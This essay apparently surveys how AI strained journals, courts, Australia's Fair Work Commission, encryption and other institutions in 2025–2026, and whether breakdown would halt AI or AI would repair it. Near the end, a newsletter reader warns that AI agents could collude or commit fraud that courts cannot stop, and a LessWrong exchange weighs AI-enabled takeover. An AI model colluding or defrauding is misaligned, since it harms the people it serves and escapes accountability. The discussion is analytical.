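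Rich countries today start with much that Britain lacked in 1800, including professional police, factory inspectors and votes for almost all adults. They may only need to adapt these institutions instead of inventing them. But that advantage will shrink if AI weakens the institutions first.

AI could speed up some of the work. It could find a rise in deaths within days, draft a law overnight and help inspectors check thousands of factories. But slow work did not cause most of the delay over sanitation. Chadwick's remedy was good and was in print by 1842, though he wrongly believed that bad smells caused disease. Cities took almost 30 more years to start paying for it on a large scale. AI could have saved Chadwick a lot of work on his report, but property owners would still have refused to pay for the sewers.

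## Gains and strains in the same institutions, 2025 to 2026

Parish registers failed in industrial Britain partly because people moved to the towns faster than clerks could record them. AI can overload an office even when nobody moves, because it makes the submissions the office has to check much easier to produce. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of stories and temporarily stopped accepting them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) begins its study of American courts with this episode and points out that a federal court can't simply stop hearing cases.

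### How cheap production overloads the people who check

A hypothetical office can review 100 cases a day and receives 90. If AI makes applications easier to write and 30% more arrive, the office receives 117 a day and its backlog grows by 17 a day. After 100 days, the backlog is 1,700 cases and a new case has to wait 17 days. If applications then fell back to 90 a day, the office could clear only ten old cases a day, so the backlog that took 100 days to build up would take 170 days to clear. Had applications risen by only 10%, to 99 a day, the office would have kept up.

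The office could avoid a backlog by spending about 15% less time on each case. Nobody outside would see a queue, but more mistakes would get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes how this can lead reviewers to keep approving cases at the usual rate while hardly examining them, or to judge applications by the applicant's reputation instead of their contents.

When applications and papers take less effort to write, each one can also become harder to judge. A long, careful application was evidence that the applicant was serious when it took weeks to write. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem for scientific journals. Researchers know how good their own work is, but an editor sees only how ambitious a paper looks. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of work to write, which discouraged weak researchers from imitating strong ones. As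 AI reduces that work, the editor has to demand ever broader papers to tell the two groups apart, and broader papers take longer to review. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible choices. Reviewers then volunteer less time because they expect it to achieve less.

The result depends on the editor being unable to see quality directly. If the editor could, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. So a good way to sort papers before review could matter more than extra reviewers. Polished prose no longer helps with this sorting. According to research that Achim cites, more sophisticated writing goes with a higher chance of publication in manuscripts that people wrote alone, but a lower chance in those written with AI's help.

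AI can check work as well as produce it, but *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that this won't close the gap between production and checking, because a better model lets one person produce many more plausible papers without making each one proportionately easier to check. That argument is too general, since a computer can check a formal proof very easily but no program can settle whether an employer dismissed someone unfairly. If the paper is right about the mechanism, the strain should be worst where checking needs human judgment and the institution can't turn people away.

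### Mathematical proofs and ordinary papers

AI brought major gains in mathematics in late 2026. On October 26, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof also settles several related problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Four days later, OpenAI released a proof about the fastest way to multiply two very large tables of numbers. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) explains that for tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows as n to the power 2.25, rather than the power of 2 that many researchers had expected.

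These proofs put surprisingly little strain on referees. OpenAI formalized the local smoothing proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, within a day of its models finding it, and volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as quickly.

The strain comes from ordinary papers. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. For much of the 20th century, the number of published papers grew by only 4 to 6% a year.

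There is fairly good evidence that AI is responsible for part of this. In one study that Achim cites, researchers who adopted language models then wrote between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background, though they may have been unusually productive anyway. AI can have this effect without anyone cheating. In *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026), a mathematician uses AI to find an old lemma, catch a false step and speed up a program. She writes every line of the proof herself, but finishes in half the time. If all her colleagues did the same, referees would receive twice as many papers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) gives the general rule that if researchers write k times as many papers and reviewers have no more time, each paper gets 1/k as much reviewing time.

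But the shortage of reviewers began before AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. On one large submission system, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled, though, so reviewers probably accepted about as many in total as before. In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, Goldman (2026), who thinks mathematics could manage without journals, says that colleagues were complaining about the publishing system long before AI.

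Mathematicians also have to decide who deserves credit for proofs produced with AI. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines someone who obtains a new theorem from an AI system after hundreds of prompts. The person chose the problem and guided the search, the system wrote the argument, and other people may have to check whether it is correct. Trombetti has built a website where mathematicians can examine and correct such proofs in public. Harlev (2026), a PhD student, wants universities to state in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work they expect to remain valuable, a proposal he makes in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*.

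Senior mathematicians are worried too. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he fears for his job, but he argues that nobody should keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) describes his colleagues as both fascinated and uneasy. FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, is surveying researchers about how it should change.

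Journals are under strain but have not broken down, since they still review papers and reject bad ones. Parts of mathematics have already adapted well, with programs that check formal proofs and authors who run their drafts through AI before posting them. Other remedies burden outsiders. For example, arXiv's endorsement rule keeps out some junk but makes posting harder for independent scholars and people entering from new fields.

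### Lawsuits without lawyers

AI's main benefit to the courts is that it helps people who can't afford a lawyer put together a better case. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen them file better complaints and more informed replies to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. But she found that one reply, which had seemed to make sense, cited cases that didn't exist.

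Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000. Cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

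These cases also involve more paperwork. A docket entry records an event such as a motion, a reply or an order. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers had 158% more entries per court in their first six months than before AI, because the number of these cases per court had nearly doubled and each case had 38% more entries. In cases with lawyers, entries rose by 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

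Yet the cases don't take any longer, and they end in much the same way. Among cases without lawyers that finished within six months, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. If AI had mainly encouraged hopeless lawsuits, dismissals should have risen more. Federal courts therefore have more work but have not broken down. Delays may still come, since most of the extra paperwork dates from 2025. The figures also can't show whether judges give each case less thought. Congress sets the number of judges, and current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions.

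Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the pattern fits AI well. Nearly all the growth is among plaintiffs rather than defendants. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a clear written account is most of what a plaintiff needs to begin, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year before AI. *The New Pro Se*, another study of federal filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The two studies probably use mostly the same records, so the second adds little independent support.

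Software that detects AI writing gives more direct but less reliable evidence. It flagged 18% of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from early 2026, compared with one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers, and that paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Only one flag among the 800 earlier complaints suggests that false alarms are rare, although lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints. If paraphrasing hid some AI writing from the software, the true share would be higher than 18%.

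Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their detectors on filings with invented citations, where they could be confident that someone had used AI, and estimated that more than a third of the county's complaints show signs of it. AI use is clearly common, but the exact rate is unknown.

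Causes other than AI also add to the courts' load. Colorado's federal court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 this year, partly because of a wave of immigration petitions, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Maritza Braswell, one of the court's magistrate judges, carefully reads each filing from people without lawyers, according to Kim's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). In Australia, the Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving people without lawyers in the last fiscal year, up from 477. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

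### Invented citations

Invented citations get the most publicity, but courts may be handling them better than the rest of the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings containing AI-invented material. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that the database had more than 1,200 cases in April 2026, when Charlotin said the rate was still rising. By late November it had 2,334. A separate British list of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

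But new cases now seem to be slowing. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives Charlotin's figures for this year as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Some recent cases may not have reached the database yet, so the true fall is probably smaller. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the slowdown, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

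Courts and publishers have adapted as well. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 over AI errors. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis is adding a notice to decisions that mention unverifiable citations, so that a lawyer who finds an invented case in a real judgment is less likely to cite it again. AI can still cite a real case but misdescribe what the judge decided, and checking for that takes much longer than checking whether the case exists.

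### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national tribunal for workplace disputes, is probably the institution closest to breakdown. Hammond expected AI to overload agencies like this, though mostly in the 2030s. The commission received just over 30,000 applications and other filings a year before 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25. APSCo's *The impact of Generative AI on the Fair Work Commission* gives a projection of 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26.

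The evidence that AI is a cause is better for the Fair Work Commission than for most courts. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said that its workload had risen by more than 70% in three years and that nothing in the labor market explained the increase, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026). The increase coincided with the spread of AI tools and of AI-sounding language in applications. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* reports that about 40% of applicants in a survey for the commission had used AI, though this doesn't show how many of them would have applied without it.

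iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the commission now finds it harder to pick out weak cases quickly and more often misses its 12-week target for deciding cases. Applications from people who say their employer illegally dismissed them, for example for making a complaint, have doubled. Before such a case can go to court, a conciliator holds a conference to help the two sides settle. These conferences could last more than two hours, but the commission has limited them to one hour.

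Lawyers criticized the change. In *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026), Hatcher replies that waiting times would otherwise have risen to 3.5 months within half a year, and longer after that. If every conference had lasted two hours, halving them would let the same conciliators handle twice as many, which supports his argument. He also says that people don't need to argue the merits of their case to settle it.

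Whether this counts as breakdown depends on how often people settle in the shorter conferences, since the commission must by law make all reasonable attempts to resolve disputes. If people settle as often as before, the commission has become more efficient, but if many more leave without a settlement, it has kept its queue short by passing disputes to the courts or leaving workers to give up. The commission is also adding an online portal and testing an AI tool that makes preliminary assessments of workplace agreements, though it says AI takes no part in decisions. Since October 20, applicants have had to disclose their use of AI and check what it wrote. This rule may reduce errors, but it won't reduce the number of real disputes. The commission expects to be $15 million short of funds by 2030.

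### Flaws, repairs and the November outages

AI can find security flaws before criminals do, but somebody then has to repair them. The best example of a flaw caught in time is in HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate to become a US standard. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the attack about 18 quintillion times easier. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report.

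HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to replace it. Reviewers examine candidates to find such flaws before people rely on them, and AI improved this review. This is a successful adaptation, although it shows how much human reviewers can miss.

Older systems are harder to fix. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the largest RSA number publicly factored had been 829 bits long since 2020. In September 2026, two engineers using AI coding agents raised the record to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896. One of them, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, said that many organizations with large computing clusters could now break 1024-bit keys. Organizations that still use such keys have to find and replace every one, which usually takes far longer than 16 days.

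Repairs can also cause failures. Suppose a team can properly test 20 software updates a week, and AI finds enough flaws to require 30. The team must either delay 10 updates, leaving some flaws unfixed, or test every update less carefully, and a badly tested update can shut down the system it was supposed to protect.

Outages from November 11 to 17 hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI was not behind its outage, but the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's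 outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

The causal evidence is thin because it rests on one official's explanation of one outage. Security teams are under strain, but even if the explanation is right, a temporary outage after a bad repair is ordinary disruption. Disruption would become breakdown if an organization fell so far behind that it could no longer keep its systems both safe and running.

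### Computing students and first jobs

Universities and employers face a different problem because fewer students are studying computing. US undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science dropped by more than 12% in fall 2026, although total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports two-year declines of 18% for undergraduate programs and 27% for graduate ones. The undergraduate figures imply a drop of about 7% in the first year, so the decline is accelerating.

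AI now writes a great deal of software, so companies can produce more of it with the same staff. Students may reasonably decide to study something else. But the enrollment figures don't record why students chose their subjects, and AI is a weaker explanation for the graduate programs, because most of their students come from abroad and the US government has made visas harder to get.

Employment studies disagree about whether the students are right to worry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, even after they allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had no similar decline. This fits the idea that AI replaces what people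 learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience. But technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. On average, chatbots had not changed pay or hours by more than a percent or two. Shah and Levy also cite Johnston and Makridis (2026), who found that AI raised output, employment and wages. These results don't necessarily contradict the American payroll study. If young people make up a tenth of workers and their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only 1.3%, which a small rise among older workers would offset.

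None of this amounts to institutional breakdown. The number of Americans starting computer science degrees fell by about half after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later recovered. A shortage of entry-level jobs could do lasting harm if employers stop training beginners and run out of experienced staff ten years later, but it is too early to see that in the data.

Universities may be less prepared for AI that acts on a student's behalf. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested the public rules of five universities in Western Australia against 15 imagined situations, such as an AI system representing a student in an appeal. The rules gave a complete answer in 20 of the 75 combinations: 16 of the 25 where AI only assisted a person, four of the 25 where a person delegated a task to it, and none of the 25 where it acted largely by itself. In the other 55, the usual problem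 was that the rules named someone to consult but gave that person no criteria or procedure for deciding.

Poudyal did all the scoring alone and read only public documents. The results show gaps in the rules but don't show that staff are overloaded, and a sensible dean might still handle many of these cases without trouble. A university could fill most of the gaps cheaply by stating who decides, on what grounds, and how a student can appeal.

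### Diagnosis without an overload

AI has produced impressive results in medicine, with little sign so far that it is straining medical institutions. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system got 83% of very hard cases right, while doctors with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

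This would be a large gain if it carried over to real patients. Hospital doctors can also examine patients and consult specialists, so the study probably exaggerates the system's advantage over a hospital. It also can't show whether patients would live longer, so medicine has strong evidence of a new ability but not yet of a gain in health.

The mechanism that strains courts is weaker in hospitals because chatbots can write lawsuits but can't create sick patients. People also have to get past a receptionist or triage nurse before taking up much of a doctor's time, and diagnostic AI does some of the checking itself. It could still add to hospitals' workload if it prompted worried people to ask for more tests or found many small abnormalities that doctors had to investigate.

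Regulators might become overloaded before hospitals do, as in Hammond's scenario, where new drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration. An increase in overdue decisions would be good evidence of this if it followed a surge in applications. Without that surge, the delays could be due to staff cuts unrelated to new drugs, since the US government announced in 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency.

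## Would failing institutions stop AI progress, or AI repair them?

A period in which AI makes great discoveries while courts and tribunals fall behind could end in two ways without anybody planning it. Failing institutions could stop AI progress by depriving developers of something they need, or AI could become good enough at administration to repair the institutions within a few years. A mixed transition lasts for decades only if both effects are weak.

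### What AI developers need from institutions

AI developers need investors because developers have to pay for computing power long before it earns any money. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that only two things drive AI progress: cheaper computing, which works slowly, and growing investment, which works quickly but depends on market sentiment. Investment would be difficult to restart once it stopped, so wolajacy thinks a deliberate pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. If that is right, a financial crisis could have the same effect, whether or not AI caused it.

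Developers also need electricity, a grid connection, and advanced chips, most of which come from one company, TSMC, in Taiwan. They need courts to enforce supply contracts and long leases, and enough public consent to get building permits and keep politicians from banning their products.

AI companies can buy substitutes for some of the institutions they depend on more easily than others. A company can take its disputes to private arbitration and run its own gas turbines, but nobody can quickly build a second TSMC. Training a new model hardly depends on some of the institutions that AI strained most in 2025 and 2026, such as journals and workplace tribunals, so these could get much worse without slowing AI. Even if training stopped, people could still use existing models to write lawsuits.

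### The "social singularity"

People may also stop AI on purpose. Jedlička criticizes Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out this opposition, and argues that people react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organize against it before it takes any.

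Jedlička calls this reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays do not qualify. The name plays on the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself explosively. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, making the prediction of superintelligence self-defeating.

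He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He doesn't predict who would win. The radicals might halt AI, everyone might ignore their warnings, or a government might crush an uprising and emerge stronger. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union's social security could soften the loss of jobs, for example, and China's Communist Party can control both AI and what people say about it.

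The paper does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites and the Captain Swing rioters, who did not stop Britain from mechanizing. Nuclear power supports his case better. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because of public opposition, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity also mattered. But France kept building reactors and eventually got most of its electricity from them. If AI followed the same pattern, opposition in one country would move development abroad without stopping it.

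### Opposition to data centers

Data centers are the easiest part of AI for the public to obstruct, because they need land, power and local permits. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this roughly matched the total for all of 2025, and that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

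These figures overstate the opposition's strength. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so 500 is just over 1% of them, although some of those may be places where developers most want to build. A short delay counts the same as a cancellation, and a developer who loses in one county can try the next. The numbers fell in the second quarter, to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that most states had at least one local pause, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York's example.

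Physical shortages may matter as much as protest. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, describes a February study by the energy research firm Sightline Climate of 140 projects that developers planned to finish in 2026, which together would need 16 gigawatts of power. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed by limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so a site begun in March 2026 would normally open between March and September 2027.

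A grid that can't connect new customers is failing at part of its job, so these shortages are some evidence that weak institutions slow AI. But a town council that refuses a permit because its residents object is working as it should. If the council stopped functioning, or could no longer enforce its decisions, a company might find it easier to build. Breakdown could therefore speed up AI by removing the bodies that restrain it.

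### The NSA's request

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has slowed one kind of AI research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

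On December 6, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The next day, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited anonymous sources who said all three had. Google's research had come almost to a standstill in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The companies were more guarded in public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them to the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The statement announced no pause. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports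 that they are also restricting access to the research.

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and it wants to see important findings first. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, though it keeps this kind of regulation quiet.

The NSA's request seems to have been effective, but it covers a narrow subject. If the companies keep training models to be better at mathematics in general, those models will probably get better at breaking codes too. The NSA also had the experts to understand the findings, and it had to persuade only three companies. An agency with less expertise might have missed the danger, and even the NSA would find it much harder to persuade hundreds of companies in several countries. Secrecy also prevents voters and courts from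 judging how well the NSA uses its power.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has also slowed its own work. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. On November 30 he announced two steps (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text, by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

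The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic continued it, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

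Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would delay superintelligence that long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

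Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland adds little independent support. The model also deals with the speed of AI research. If institutions take decades to adopt AI, a few weeks' delay in research may affect them even less.

### Whether smarter systems would end coordination problems

Even if nothing stops AI, it might repair the institutions it has strained. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that keeping AI safe would be a never-ending institutional struggle. A commenter on LessWrong replied that powerful AI would completely change the prospects for coordination, provided people could control or align it. The commenter doubted that people with access to systems vastly more competent than humans would still face today's institutional difficulties, and expected the critical period to last a few decades at most.

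Casper answered that the disagreement seemed to depend on whether AI would be so powerful that a small regime would inevitably take control from ordinary institutions, or ought to. He thought this unlikely because power is embedded in complex structures that are hard to overthrow. Nuclear weapons, for example, could have given one country control of the world in the 1940s, but none achieved it. He also warned that people could use a belief in such a takeover to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied expecting a small regime and said that being smarter solves most coordination problems, and can do so honestly. Casper apologized for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted a takeover. The exchange did not settle how greater intelligence would bring people to agree.

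Some problems would remain even if everybody knew the best solution. Suppose a simpler court procedure would save the public $100 million a year and cost lawyers $30 million. AI could design the procedure and propose that the public pay the lawyers $40 million a year, which would leave both sides better off. But a later parliament could stop the payments, and lawyers who expected this would oppose the reform. AI could help monitor the promise to pay, but parliament would still have to accept being bound by it.

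A reader of Forethought's newsletter shares Hammond's hope that AI agents could make bargaining easier, but warns that they could also collude or commit fraud and that courts might be unable to stop them. The reader thinks getting the benefits without these harms requires shared infrastructure for holding agents to account, which somebody would have to build first.

### Results in government and the courts

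We can't predict from present uses of AI what far more capable systems would do, but we can see some of the obstacles. AI has worked fairly well on narrow tasks with results that officials can count. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. The Treasury's own figure doesn't show how much it would have recovered without machine learning.

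It is harder to tell whether AI makes officials more productive. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 of them Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

Research on bail shows how a good prediction can fail to change an institution. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a program on past cases in New York City. In their simulation, following its advice could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider a simpler risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. A more accurate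 score might have done better, but judges could still have ignored it.

AI can also make a bad policy work faster. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Better software would have reduced some errors, but people chose the harsh repayment rules, and officials refused to listen to parents.

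Barak thinks AI would be especially useful for overseeing governments. Officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in a huge number of documents. It might also be safe to show the monitor secrets that no human watchdog could see, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. For this to work, legislatures, courts and journalists would need access to strong models, and the government they were watching would have to hand over the documents.

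### Would a pause give institutions time to adapt?

If AI can't repair institutions quickly, people may need more time to do it themselves. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak doubts that a pause would automatically give people useful time. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to deal with climate change. He fears that AI is more like climate change, because its risks may be diffuse, politically disputed and gradual until they suddenly become urgent.

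He is more persuaded by the argument that a pause would let alignment research catch up. But he worries that if companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Companies already ahead could also keep their lead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the position of countries that already had the bomb. He still wants governments to keep a verified pause as an option.

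Extra time most helps an institution that knows what to do and has started doing it. An organization that is already replacing weak encryption keys could get a lot done in four months, but that time would do little for a tribunal that can't afford more conciliators or a parliament that can't agree on what to change.

### Four combinations

The two effects can each be weak or strong, which gives four kinds of future.

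| | AI repairs institutions slowly | AI repairs institutions quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown barely slows AI** | A long mixed transition | A short mixed transition |
| **Breakdown stops AI** | Stagnation | Stops and restarts |

In a long mixed transition, discoveries continue for decades while courts, schools and regulators struggle. The evidence from 2026 fits this best, since the restrictions so far have been narrow or brief and the repairs have been modest. Such a transition would also leave the most time for gradual disempowerment or accumulative risk to develop.

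Casper's commenter expects something like a short mixed transition. Whether it ends well depends on who directs the repairs to institutions, because AI can also make a dictator's courts efficient.

If AI progress stalled, people would be left with damaged institutions and the models they already had. New cures and proofs would become rarer, but people could still use AI to overwhelm courts or spread propaganda. Institutions would recover only as fast as people could repair them, and AI development might then resume, possibly in another country.

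If institutional breakdown stops AI progress and AI can also repair institutions quickly, progress might stop, resume once the institutions recover, and stop again at the next failure. The repairs would have to rely on existing models, because nobody would be training better ones. If the first stop came before those models could repair institutions, progress would stagnate. Governments could try to prevent these failures by slowing AI whenever courts or power grids began to fall behind, but they would need to notice the trouble early and still have enough authority to act.

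## Is the value of the future all or nothing?

The upheaval that followed printing lasted about two centuries. If AI causes one as long, it will still be very short compared with the billion years Earth may remain habitable. Some philosophers conclude that anyone who cares about all future generations should care most about whether humanity gets through such a period, and much less about the state of its courts and schools afterwards. That conclusion is much easier to defend if the long-run future will be either extremely good or nearly worthless.

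### The case for putting survival first

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead.

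In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated how many future lives an existential catastrophe could prevent. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. If people settle space and run minds on computers, his estimate of the number of future lives rises to at least 10^52.

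The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. Someone who thinks we owe more to people already alive would give these totals less weight.

The same reasoning favors safety over speed, as Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste*. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, as much as avoiding 10 million years of delay.

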